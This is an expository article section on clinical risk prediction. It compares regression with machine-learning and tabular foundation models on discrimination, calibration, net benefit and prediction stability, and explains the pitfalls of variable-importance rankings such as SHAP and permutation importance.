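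These limits may not last. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that TabPFN 3 accepts up to a million training rows, whereas Shaktah and colleagues had to cut their largest dataset to 100,000 patients for version 2.5. Ebrahim tested the calibration of the current version, 3.5. Older versions' results on large databases are therefore a poor guide to the newest one's performance.

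### What makes the gain larger

A complex model can rank patients better only if the data contain a pattern that the simple model can't represent. The most familiar example is a curved relationship. Suppose 5% of 800 patients with normal blood sodium die, as do 20% of 100 patients with low sodium and 20% of 100 with high sodium. A logistic regression that uses sodium as a straight line can't assign higher risk to both extremes than to the middle. Because the extremes are equally dangerous, the best line is flat and the AUC is 0.50. A boosted model can assign higher risk to both extremes, which gives an AUC of 0.66. Interactions can produce a similar gap, for example if a drug is dangerous only for patients with kidney disease.

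Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl (2025), in *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability*, used simulated patients to compare Cox regression with a random survival forest and DeepHit, a deep network for survival data. When the simulated effects were linear, Cox regression was always best, although its lead shrank as the number of patients grew. When the simulations included nonlinear effects or interactions, the opaque models were better with as few as 500 patients.

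The team then used six real datasets. The table gives the C-index, the equivalent of the AUC for survival data. For the two imaging datasets, the Cox column is for a Cox model with a penalty that removes weak predictors.

| Outcome | Patients | Events | Predictors | Cox | Forest | DeepHit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New type 2 diabetes | 5,957 | 456 | 13 | 0.752 | 0.734 | 0.747 |
| Death with a diabetic foot ulcer | 253 | 92 | 10 | 0.724 | 0.714 | 0.718 |
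| Death after a heart attack | 500 | 215 | 16 | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| Death after admission with severe illness | 8,873 | 6,036 | 14 | 0.571 | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| Alzheimer's disease (imaging) | 285 | 34 | 55 | 0.712 | 0.773 | 0.726 |
| Death with head and neck cancer (imaging) | 451 | 56 | 107 | 0.611 | 0.719 | 0.683 |

The opaque models gained nothing in three of the four datasets without imaging. In the fourth, a study of severely ill patients, the forest gained 0.038. The gains with imaging are much larger, but they come from datasets with 34 and 56 events. Penalizing the Cox model also made a large difference in the imaging datasets. Without the penalty, the Cox model for Alzheimer's disease had a C-index of 0.558, so comparing the forest with ordinary Cox regression would have shown a gain of 0.215 instead of 0.061.

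The team also measured how much each dataset needed the opaque model by blending the two predictions:

$$\text{blend} = (1-\lambda)\times\text{Cox} + \lambda\times\text{opaque model}$$

The forest's weight in the blend with Cox regression, λ, was chosen to give the best ranking of patients. It averaged 0.14 for diabetes and 0.20 for heart attacks, so the best blend was mostly Cox regression. For the severely ill patients, λ was above 0.70. A hospital could use the same method on its own data to check whether an opaque model captures anything its existing regression misses.

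#### Sample size

The diabetes study and the study of severely ill patients had roughly similar numbers of people, but the second had 13 times as many events. Models learn about risk mainly from the less common outcome, so its count is a better guide to how much they can learn than the number of patients. That count was 456 events in the diabetes study and 2,837 non-events in the study of severely ill patients.

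Hu cites research in which random forests needed more than 20 times as many events per predictor as logistic regression. If ten events per predictor were enough for a regression with 20 predictors, and 10% of patients had the outcome, the regression would need 2,000 patients and the forest more than 40,000. Many clinical datasets are between those sizes. Foundation models may avoid this limit because they are pretrained. However, Wu and colleagues also found a large gain with 289 patients for CatBoost, which is not pretrained, so the limit is not a strict rule.

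More patients won't help a complex model discriminate better than a simple one if there is no complicated pattern to find. This may be why the gain in the very large Ontario study was so small.

#### Many predictors and repeated measurements

Christodoulou and colleagues found 23 comparisons of machine learning with regression that used more than 100 predictors. The median difference in AUC was −0.005, slightly in favour of regression, although supporters of machine learning often say that its advantage appears when there are hundreds of predictors. All 23 comparisons were at high risk of bias, so this is weak evidence, but the bias would more likely have helped machine learning than hurt it. Extra predictors are useful only if they add information. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models* reports that when predictors were added in order of importance, the early ones supplied most of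 the information and later ones added less and less.

Repeated measurements are a more promising source of gains, and Hu lists handling them among the strengths of machine learning. A patient in intensive care may have 200 blood-pressure readings, and a regression usually uses a summary of them, such as the lowest reading or the average. A deep network can use the whole sequence and might learn that a slow fall over six hours is more dangerous than one brief dip. But a good summary can capture much of this information. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models* cites evidence that models based on simple counts of events in the record can perform comparably to networks that read the events in order.

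#### Noise

Clinical outcomes depend on many things that nobody records. Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that machine learning works best where the inputs nearly determine the answer, as in handwriting recognition, and that clinical prediction is usually much noisier. Rudin expects simple models to do well on clinical data because of this noise. Hu concludes that hospitals would often gain more from better data than from a more complex algorithm. This probably applies to the readmission models, which had no laboratory results.

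### Whether the simple model had a fair chance

The sodium example doesn't need an opaque model. A statistician can add a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined together, to logistic regression so that the predicted risk can fall and then rise again. The regression could then also reach an AUC of about 0.66, and anyone could look at the curve. A study that compared boosting only with the straight line would report a gain of 0.16 and attribute it to machine learning, when all of it came from allowing a curve.

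Only seven of the 71 studies in the 2019 review clearly examined nonlinear effects in their logistic regression, and 63 did not mention interactions. The review did not count these omissions as a source of bias, so even the comparisons it rated at low risk of bias may have underestimated how well a careful regression can perform.

The newer studies have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues searched over eight versions of logistic regression, which differed only in the type and strength of the penalty, but used a grid of 1,728 combinations of settings for XGBoost. Adisa also tuned only the penalty, and Shukla and Barboi used fixed settings. A penalty shrinks the weights, which helps when there are many predictors and few patients, but it cannot turn a straight-line effect into a curve. Shamsutdinova and colleagues also used straight-line effects in their Cox models, although they mention splines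 as a possible remedy. The gain of 0.038 in severely ill patients might therefore shrink if the Cox model had curves for age and blood pressure.

Each spline adds several parameters for the model to estimate, and in Ebrahim's simulations a GAM trained on only 200 patients had the worst calibration of the main models. This is a good reason to be careful with splines in a study of 289 stroke patients with many laboratory tests, but not in the readmission study, which had 290,661 admissions to train on.

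Researchers sometimes put the opaque model at a disadvantage too, as the untuned deep networks in the Chinese study and the disappointing XGBoost results in the delirium study suggest. Opaque models may therefore be able to add more than the published gains. But most of those gains include the benefit of fitting curves, which a readable model can also do, as well as the benefit of complicated interactions, which often make a model unreadable. Separating the two benefits requires a third model that has curves and a few interactions but is still readable. The Ontario study included one, an explainable boosting machine, which achieved 0.005 of CatBoost's 0.007 gain over logistic regression.

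## What a small gain in discrimination changes for patients

On tabular data, complex models usually raise the AUC by 0 to about 0.03. The clinical value of a gain that size varies, because the AUC counts every pair of patients equally, while a doctor's decision depends only on whether a patient's risk is above or below the level at which treatment starts.

The five patients in the earlier AUC example had predicted risks of 30%, 20%, 12%, 8% and 5%. The first and third died, and the AUC was 0.83. If the hospital treated everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, it would treat the first three patients. A new model that swapped the second and third patients' risks would raise the AUC to 1, but the hospital would still treat the same three. A model that instead swapped the third and fourth patients' risks would lower the AUC by the same amount, to 0.67, and the hospital would fail to treat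 the third patient, who died.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that takes account of the consequences of decisions:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here *t* is the risk at which treatment starts, and *n* is the number of patients. *TP* is the number of patients with a predicted risk above *t* who have the event, and *FP* is the number above *t* who do not.

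The weight on false positives comes from the threshold *t*, the risk at which treating a patient and not treating them are equally good. If treatment does good *B* for a patient who would have the event and harm *H* to one who would not, then *tB* = (1 − *t*)*H*, so the weight is *H*/*B* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A doctor who starts treatment at a 10% risk therefore considers a missed event nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and one who starts at 5% considers it 19 times as bad.

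*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) shows how a threshold can be derived from a treatment's benefits and harms. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. For someone with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the benefit and the harm are equal, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

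The table compares two invented models in 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the event, with a threshold of 10%.

| Strategy | Events found | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Model A | 70 | 270 | 0.040 |
| Model B | 73 | 261 | 0.044 |

For model A, the calculation is 0.070 − 0.270/9. Per 1,000 patients, model B finds three more events and raises nine fewer false alarms, and avoiding those nine false alarms counts as much as finding one more event. The gain of 0.004 is therefore equivalent to correctly treating four more patients per 1,000 with no added false alarms. If the models' scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without the event, the AUCs are about 0.77 for A and 0.795 for B, a typical gain for a complex model.

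The value of a gain in AUC can depend on the threshold, so researchers often draw a decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers and colleagues insist that researchers first decide which thresholds are reasonable. In their invented example about prostate biopsies, no threshold above 20% is reasonable, and using the model is better than biopsying everyone unless the threshold is below 2% or 3%.

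*A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (October 2026) is a good example of how to report such an analysis. It specifies the decision, whether to skip a heart scan and go straight to an invasive test, and reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at several thresholds. Such reporting used to be rare. Hu notes that only one of the 71 studies in the 2019 review of machine learning and logistic regression reported clinical utility.

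### When the gain is worth having

In classical decision theory, any increase in net benefit, however small, is worth having. Vickers and colleagues accept this in principle but point out that it leaves out the time and effort of collecting data and running the model.

If a health service used model B instead of model A for 100,000 people, 300 more of those due to have a heart attack would get the heart drug, which would prevent 30 heart attacks. B would also raise 900 fewer false alarms, so 600 fewer people would take the drug overall, which would avoid six serious side effects. Together, that makes 36 fewer serious events, or 360 in a national programme for a million people. A clinic with 1,000 patients a year would avoid about one event every three years.

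The people who defend small gains are therefore right about large programmes, provided the model runs automatically on data the health service already holds, because the extra cost per patient is then close to zero. The gain can disappear if B needs an additional test. To account for the test, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 200, the harm of testing is 1/200, or 0.005. Subtracting this from B's net benefit leaves 0.039, slightly less than A's.

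A study of 1,000 patients could not establish such a gain, because a difference of three events could easily be due to chance. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should still choose the option with the higher expected benefit, just as a commuter should take the bus route that is faster on average even if the difference is not statistically significant. That is sensible when the options are otherwise equal. But a hospital that replaces a readable model with an opaque one loses the ability to read the model, so it has good reason to want firmer evidence of the gain.

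### How a hospital can lose the gain

Poor calibration can easily cancel a gain of 0.004. Suppose model B predicts half the true risk, so doctors who treat at a predicted risk of 10% are actually treating at 20%. With the same bell curves, they would find about 45 events and have about 90 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.035. Patients would do better with model A, even though B would still have the higher AUC.

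The effect can be much larger. *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma*, a January 2026 study, used scans to predict a chemical change in the DNA of brain tumours. Recalibrating its best model raised the net benefit from 0.143 to 0.264 at the same threshold. Recalibration usually takes this form, with *a* and *b* estimated from local patients' outcomes:

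$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

The intercept *a* raises or lowers all the risks, and the slope *b* spreads them out or pulls them together.

Recalibration cannot replace missing information. The review *Artificial intelligence in clinical thrombosis and hemostasis* describes a model of bleeding risk that Mora and colleagues built using data from more than 49,000 patients. It did well on patients from the same registry but worse than older, simpler scores in an outside group, possibly because 14 of its inputs were missing there. A model with few inputs is less exposed to this problem.

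### How well calibrated the newest models are

Ebrahim's simulations covered the tabular foundation models TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2. In October 2026, before the main run, Ebrahim registered the protocol, including the rules for calling one model better than another. The reference model was a penalized logistic regression designed for rare events. The other comparison models included a GAM and LightGBM, a boosting program.

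The 48 main scenarios combined four kinds of relationship between predictors and outcome, three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%) and four training sample sizes, from 200 to 3,000 patients. Ten more scenarios added difficulties such as 22 useless predictors. The main measure of error was the average gap between the predicted risk and the true risk of patients with similar predictions. The table shows the number of main scenarios in which each foundation model did better or worse than the penalized regression.

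| Model | Better | About equal | Worse | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| TabICLv2 | 4 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Mitra-v2 | 2 | 44 | 0 | 2 |

All the better results came from samples of 200 patients with an event rate of 3%, or about six events per sample. The margins were wide, so "about equal" is a loose judgment.

Ebrahim also ran 1,000 scenarios with randomly chosen settings, and the foundation models did better in these than in the 48 fixed scenarios. Their error was more than one percentage point lower than the regression's in 25% to 38% of the random scenarios, mostly those with few patients and many predictors, and it was never more than one percentage point higher. The results of the fixed scenarios therefore depend partly on Ebrahim's choice of settings, and the paper's conclusion that foundation models are "not a shortcut" to calibration is a little too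 strong for small samples.

The finding about sample size applies to every kind of model. Ebrahim counted a model as adequately calibrated if its average prediction was within one percentage point of the true average (0.3 points at the 3% event rate), its calibration slope was between 0.9 and 1.1, and its calibration intercept was within 0.1 of zero. With 3,000 patients, the penalized regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 met this standard in 75% to 83% of samples at an event rate of 30%, 63% to 78% at 10%, and 35% to 50% at 3%. A hospital with 3,000 past patients and an outcome this rare therefore has at best an even chance of getting an adequately calibrated model with any of the three.

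TabICLv2 did much worse, with 8% to 13% of samples meeting the standard at an event rate of 10%. The main cause seems to be a default setting that makes its predictions more extreme. When Ebrahim changed this setting, the share rose to between 62% and 71%.

With 200 patients, the GAM's error was 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 for the penalized regression. The GAM did worst even when the simulated effects were smooth curves, which it is designed to fit.

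Recalibration on 500 local patients removed most of the differences between models. Afterwards, TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2 were about equal to the penalized regression in all 58 scenarios, as was Mitra-v2 in the 57 where it ran. Ebrahim also tried recalibration on real data where the event rate differed between the training and test patients. In a set of sepsis records, 4.9% of the training patients died, compared with 19% of the test patients. The regression and the foundation models had average errors of 12 to 14 percentage points, which recalibration reduced to about 3. But hospitals should not recalibrate routinely, because when a model had already learned from 3,000 patients in the same population, recalibrating on 500 usually increased its error, by up to about one point.

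A simulation cannot show how often real patients resemble the simulated ones. The main scenarios had eight predictors, no missing values and no changes in how hospitals record a diagnosis. The simulation also involved no doctors or treatments, so it cannot show whether better calibration would have changed a decision. Ebrahim labels the real-data results exploratory because that part of the study departed from the registered plan.

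### Emergency admission in older English patients

In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (August 2026), Aslam, Chapman and colleagues had to weigh discrimination against calibration in real data. They used GP records to predict which patients aged 65 or over would have an emergency hospital admission within a year. About 20% of these patients did. The team wanted to help GPs choose patients for a medicines review.

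Three models were trained on 570,125 patients and tested on 63,347 others. The first was a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. It kept 548 predictors, so a person can look up any weight but would struggle to understand the whole model. The second was a random forest, and the third was a deep network that used the order and timing of events in each patient's record.

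| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC in test patients | Calibration slope in test patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.705 | 0.733 | 0.817 |
| Random forest | 0.734 | 0.710 | 0.759 |
| Deep network | 0.712 | 0.702 | 0.391 |

The team recommends the regression, which had the highest AUC and the best slope in the test patients. But in cross-validation, where the team repeatedly held back part of the training data, the random forest's AUC was 0.029 higher than the regression's. With so many patients, chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. It may have happened because the team gave admitted patients extra weight when training the final regression and forest, but not in cross-validation.

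The calibration results are also hard to interpret. The slopes were measured after recalibration, which should have brought them close to 1, so a slope of 0.391 is surprising. Another measure, the average gap between predicted and observed risk in groups of patients, ranks the models in the opposite order, with the network best at 0.008 and the regression worst at 0.013. The paper describes the regression as the only model that needs no correction, but its appendix reports that all three overestimated risk before recalibration. Extra weight on admitted patients would cause such overestimates.

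Aslam and colleagues argue that a model with an AUC of 0.71 and accurate risks is more useful than one with an AUC of 0.73 that overestimates risk by 15 percentage points. That is true if the hospital uses both models unchanged, but a health service with half a million records could recalibrate the second model and keep its better ranking. Poor calibration is a good reason to reject a model only if nobody will correct it. To choose between corrected models, the team could compare their net benefit at the risk threshold at which a GP would offer a review.

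### Different predictions for the same patient

Two models can have the same AUC and calibration but give the same patient very different risks. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2022) drew 1,000 samples of 100 simulated people from one population and fitted a penalized logistic regression to each. For one person whose true risk was 50%, the models' estimates ranged from 14% to 85%. A research team has only one sample, so it publishes one of these models without seeing the others. Riley, Pate and colleagues call the collection of models a "multiverse" in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*.

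Those regressions were all readable, so a readable model can also be very unstable. More flexible models tend to be even less stable. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained each of several models 100 times on different simulated samples. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the table shows the width, in percentage points, of the range that contained the middle 95% of a patient's predictions.

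| Model | Parameters | 500 training patients | 5,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 26 | 8 |
| Logistic regression with squared terms and interactions | 21 | 41 | 13 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 281 | 39 | 13 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 33,841 | 49 | 15 |

With 5,000 patients, all four models were correct about 74% of the time. The regression in the second row has only 21 parameters, yet it varied as much as the smaller network. This matters for the dispute over opaque models because flexibility seems to cause the instability, so a readable model that gains flexibility from curves and interactions will probably become less stable too. The comparison also favours the simplest model, since Miller and Blume generated the outcomes from a logistic regression.

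Networks have another source of variation, because their training starts from random numbers. When Miller and Blume kept the same 500 patients and changed only these numbers, the networks' predictions still varied by 11 to 14 points, while the standard regression's predictions did not vary. In this case, the networks' variation was less than a third as large as the variation from drawing new patients, although Miller and Blume describe the two as comparable.

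Unstable predictions change treatment only when they cross the threshold. Miller and Blume repeated the experiment with data from a trial in which 7% of patients died within 30 days of a heart attack, and used a threshold of about 7%. The networks' predictions varied most for patients at high risk. A patient whose prediction moves between 25% and 45% gets the same treatment, although a doctor who tells the family "25%" is being much too precise. For patients near the threshold, retraining the model could reverse the decision. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, also report that deep vein thrombosis models with similar performance gave highly varying predictions for individuals.

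If two models have the same net benefit, patients as a group do equally well with either. But if a model is unstable, an accident of sampling or a random starting number may decide who gets treated. Riley and Collins recommend that researchers check for instability by repeating the whole model-building process on, for example, 1,000 bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the original patients, to see how much each patient's prediction changes. Averaging many such models gives steadier predictions but makes a readable model hard to read. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) instead uses bootstrap samples to make a single model more stable.

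### When a small average hides a large effect

A net benefit of 0.004 can come from tiny improvements for many patients or a large improvement for a few. Suppose a drug is dangerous only for people with a rare combination of conditions. Ten patients in 1,000 have this combination and a true risk of 50%, but a simple model puts them all below the 10% threshold. A complex model that identifies them would find five more events and add five false alarms, which raises net benefit by 0.0044. This average gain is about the same as model B's, but it comes from a large change for those ten patients.

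Miller and Blume accept that a flexible model may be worth its instability when the task is to distinguish between hard cases. A higher total can also hide losses. Model B found 73 events and A found 70, but B might have found 13 that A missed and missed 10 that A found. A hospital choosing between the models should therefore look at the patients they classify differently. If most of those patients share a recognizable combination of findings, a statistician may be able to add that interaction to the simple model and keep it readable. If they have nothing in common and change each time the complex model is retrained, the gain is probably noise.

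## What a variable-importance ranking shows and what it hides

A variable-importance ranking shows how much one model relies on each predictor to make predictions for one set of patients. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that a hospital can use this to decide which tests its laboratory must do most precisely. They prefer the term "model reliance" to "importance" because the score describes a model. Most misreadings of rankings come from treating the score as a fact about the disease.

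Even as a description of the model, a variable-importance ranking depends on how researchers calculate it. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six explanation methods on deep networks that read hospital records in time order. They trained three networks for each of three tasks, such as predicting death. If a method correctly identifies the inputs a network relies on, deleting those inputs should change the prediction a lot, and deleting the others should change it little. They compared each method with a baseline that marked inputs at random.

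LIME and DeepLIFT did worse than the random baseline in three of the nine combinations. SHAP beat the baseline in all nine. But integrated gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each input as the input moves from a reference value to its actual value, beat SHAP in seven. SHAP would also have needed about 300 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality data. These results apply to deep networks and long records, whereas SHAP is fast and exact for boosted trees on an ordinary table. One weakness of the test is that a record with its main inputs deleted may resemble no real patient, and a network can behave erratically on such records.

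### Correlated predictors share credit

Suppose a model predicts death from three standardized predictors, each measured in standard deviations from its average:

$$\text{log-odds} = 0.8\times\text{age} + 0.6\times\text{creatinine} + 0.6\times\text{urea}$$

Creatinine and urea both build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose they are nearly identical in these patients and age is unrelated to either. The table gives three measures of importance.

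| Predictor | Mean absolute SHAP value | Error added by shuffling | Error added by retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Creatinine | 0.48 | 0.72 | about 0 |
| Urea | 0.48 | 0.72 | about 0 |
| Creatinine and urea together | 0.96 | 2.88 | 1.44 |

The SHAP values assume that the predictors are normally distributed. The error columns show squared error on the log-odds scale, calculated from results that Hooker and Mentch (2019) proved for linear models in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. Shuffling a standardized predictor with weight β adds 2β² to the error. Retraining without it adds β² times the share of its variance that the other predictors can't explain. For creatinine, that share is almost zero when urea is still in the model.

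Age ranks first among the single predictors on all three measures, but kidney function matters more. A patient whose kidney markers are both one standard deviation above average has log-odds 1.2 higher, compared with 0.8 for the same difference in age. The ranking hides this because it splits the effect of kidney function between two rows. The last column shows that the hospital could safely stop either kidney test, but it doesn't show the effect of stopping both, which would worsen predictions more than leaving out age.

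The remedy is to group the predictors and score each group as a whole. With permutation importance, a researcher shuffles the two markers together, so that each patient receives another patient's pair of values. Adding the markers' separate scores of 0.72 would give only 1.44, half the pair's true score of 2.88. With SHAP, the researcher adds the two markers' SHAP values for each patient, then averages the absolute totals.

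Someone still has to choose the groups. Doctors can group tests by organ, or a program can group predictors whose correlation exceeds a threshold, and the two methods may give different rankings. A large group can also rank high just because it contains many predictors. Researchers should therefore choose the groups before they see any scores. With hundreds of overlapping predictors, there may be no natural groups. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, a study of organ transplants, cites a prostate cancer dataset in which many different combinations of genes could give the same prediction. A gene could therefore receive a low score even though it carried useful information.

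### Shuffling creates impossible patients

Shuffling causes a further problem in models more flexible than the linear one in the kidney example. Hooker and Mentch describe a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy among all the patients would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. In the kidney example, shuffling would give some patients the creatinine of kidney failure and the urea of a healthy person. The training data contain no such patients, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations.

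Correlation between predictors can make a useless predictor look important. In one of Hooker and Mentch's simulations, the outcome depended only on the first of two predictors, which had a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests on 200 cases. A tree predicts by averaging the outcomes of the training cases that fall in the same region as the new case. Almost no training cases had a high first value and a low second value, so to predict the outcome for such a case, the trees had to use cases where both values were high or both were low. Changing the second predictor could therefore change the prediction, which gave that predictor a positive importance score.

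In a larger simulation with ten predictors and 2,000 cases, two correlated predictors with a true weight of 1 ranked above three independent predictors with the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. This happened with random forests and neural networks but not with linear regression, which extrapolated correctly because the simulated effects were linear.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) give another reason in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. Shuffling creatinine breaks its link with urea as well as with death, and the model's performance can fall because of either. They propose shuffling a predictor only among patients with similar values of the predictors correlated with it, so creatinine values would move only between patients with similar urea. In their simulation, this brought the scores closer to the true weights, though correlated predictors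 with little or no effect still scored somewhat too high.

This conditional importance measures what a predictor adds to the information the others already supply. A hospital that is considering dropping a test needs to know this. But it is the wrong measure for a doctor who wants to know whether kidney function matters, because creatinine and urea would both score close to zero. A letter to the editor, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, calls the high ordinary scores of correlated predictors "not outright wrong". In genetics, according to *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, high scores for a cluster of correlated markers may even help to locate the variant that matters. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, add a setting that moves the measure towards ordinary or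 conditional importance, so researchers who use it need to report the setting they chose.

Conditional importance is also hard to estimate, because it requires a model of how the predictors depend on each other. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, tried two ways of doing this with a regression that predicted Boston house prices. The predictor with the highest ordinary score, which describes local zoning, scored about 220. One method reduced this to 0.72 and the other only to 54. Both results suggest that extrapolation had inflated the original score, but they differ greatly on how much the predictor matters.

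### Marginal and conditional SHAP values

SHAP also has to make predictions for a patient when only some of the patient's values are known. Marginal SHAP fills in the missing values from patients chosen at random, while conditional SHAP takes them from patients who resemble this one on the known values.

Suppose a model uses only creatinine, with log-odds of 1.2 × creatinine, although urea is also in the table of data. The two have a correlation of 0.9 and follow bell curves. A patient has both markers two standard deviations above average, so the model's log-odds are 2.4 above average. Under marginal SHAP, knowing the patient's urea changes nothing, because the model doesn't use it. Under conditional SHAP, high urea implies that creatinine is probably high too, at about 1.8, so knowing urea alone already raises the expected log-odds by 2.16. Averaging over the two possible orders gives:

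| Method | Creatinine | Urea |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 2.40 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.32 | 1.08 |

Marginal SHAP correctly shows that the model does not use urea, so it is better for checking what a model uses. Conditional SHAP could suggest that a model relies on race when it gives race no weight. But marginal SHAP, which most programs calculate, depends on the model's predictions for patients who could not exist, a problem that conditional SHAP avoids.

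Borgonovo and colleagues give an extreme example of this from a regression that predicted house prices. It predicted a price of $6,000 for one house, but the SHAP value for the local tax rate was $448,000, and one of the predictions used to calculate it was about −$1 million. The regression included products of pairs of predictors, which can become enormous for combinations that never occur. Extrapolation had little effect on their random forest, probably because a forest averages real prices and so can't predict one outside the range in its training data. Marginal SHAP is therefore less likely to produce absurd values for tree models, although the predictor rankings from the forests in Hooker and Mentch's simulations were still wrong.

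A researcher can check for unreliable SHAP values by looking at the predictions used to calculate them. If many of those predictions lie outside the range of predictions for real patients, the SHAP values are unreliable.

### Equally accurate models can rank predictors differently

When creatinine and urea values are nearly identical, a model with weights of 1.2 on creatinine and 0 on urea makes almost the same predictions as one with 0.6 on each, or with 0 and 1.2. Creatinine ranks above age in the first model and last in the third. Each ranking correctly describes its model, but none shows which kidney marker matters more for patients.

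Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the whole range. They define a model's reliance (MR) on a predictor as a ratio of errors, and model class reliance (MCR) as the lowest and highest reliance in the Rashomon set *R*, the set of models that predict almost as well as the best one or some other reference model:

$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{error after shuffling}}{\text{error before shuffling}} \qquad\qquad MCR=\Bigl[\min_{f\in R}MR(f),\ \max_{f\in R}MR(f)\Bigr]$$

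A reliance of 1 means shuffling makes no difference, and 2 means it doubles the error. In the kidney example, the range for creatinine would start at about 1, because a model can predict well without it. The range for age would start well above 1, because every good model relies on it. This is much stronger evidence that age matters for prediction than its first place in a single ranking.

The method can also provide evidence about a secret model. Fisher and colleagues fitted flexible models to published COMPAS scores and concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors in those scores. Their conclusion assumes that at least one of their accurate models relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. The range also depends on how much extra error the analyst allows. Fisher and colleagues could calculate it for linear models and some more flexible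 regressions, but described the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no better formula can remove the disagreement. Suppose retraining can produce two equally good models, one relying more on creatinine and the other on urea. A method that describes both models correctly must give two different rankings, and one that gives the same ranking both times must misdescribe one model unless it declares a tie. A ranking of correlated predictors therefore can't be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and free of ties all at once. Conditional SHAP has the same limitation when the two predictors have equal causal effects.

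Boosted trees make the problem worse, because the first tree may split on creatinine and use up most of the information it shares with urea. In Caraker and colleagues' idealized account, if two predictors have a correlation of ρ, the one used first is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other, or about five times at a correlation of 0.9. Another random start could reverse their order. Readable models have this problem too, since a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty may keep one kidney marker and drop the other.

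#### A stroke study with three kinds of model

In *Opening the black box of artificial intelligence for clinical decision support*, Zihni, Madai and colleagues (2020) compared variable-importance rankings using data from 314 stroke patients in Berlin, of whom 88 were dead or seriously disabled three months later. They used seven predictors to fit three versions of logistic regression, a boosted model and a small neural network. The AUCs were all between 0.81 and 0.83.

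Age and initial stroke severity were among the most important predictors in all the models, but the importance of other predictors varied. Sex had considerable importance in the logistic regressions but not in the boosted model or the network. Diabetes was about as important as age in the network and also ranked high in the regressions. In the boosted model, the most important predictor after age and severity was clot-dissolving treatment, by a small margin.

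Correlation can't explain much of the disagreement, because the seven predictors overlapped very little. Chance probably explains some of it, because the team balanced the outcomes in each training set, which left only about 140 patients. The team also measured importance differently for each kind of model, using weights for the regressions, SHAP values for the boosted trees and a third method for the network. Some of the disagreement may come from these different measures. Permutation importance works for all three kinds of model, so using it throughout would have removed that doubt.

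#### How stable SHAP rankings are

Recent studies of retrained models also find more agreement at the top of the ranking than in the middle. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models to predict credit card default. The predictors ranked highest and lowest hardly changed from model to model, but those in the middle moved around a good deal.

A neural network's ranking can be unstable even among its top predictors. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained several kinds of model from different random starts, using 47 predictors of how companies ship goods. Two versions of a tree model usually shared four or five of their top five predictors, while two versions of the network shared fewer than three on average. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction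 Models* also reports that clinical networks trained on different resamples of the same patients used the predictors differently.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Clinical rankings are unlikely to be much more stable, because correlated predictors are common in medicine, where several tests often measure the same organ.

Part of the instability can come from the SHAP calculation itself. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated an approximate calculation five times for each person. A person's leading predictor stayed in first place about 96% of the time in a diabetes dataset, but only 70% in one credit dataset. Where exact calculation is possible, it removes this source of variation.

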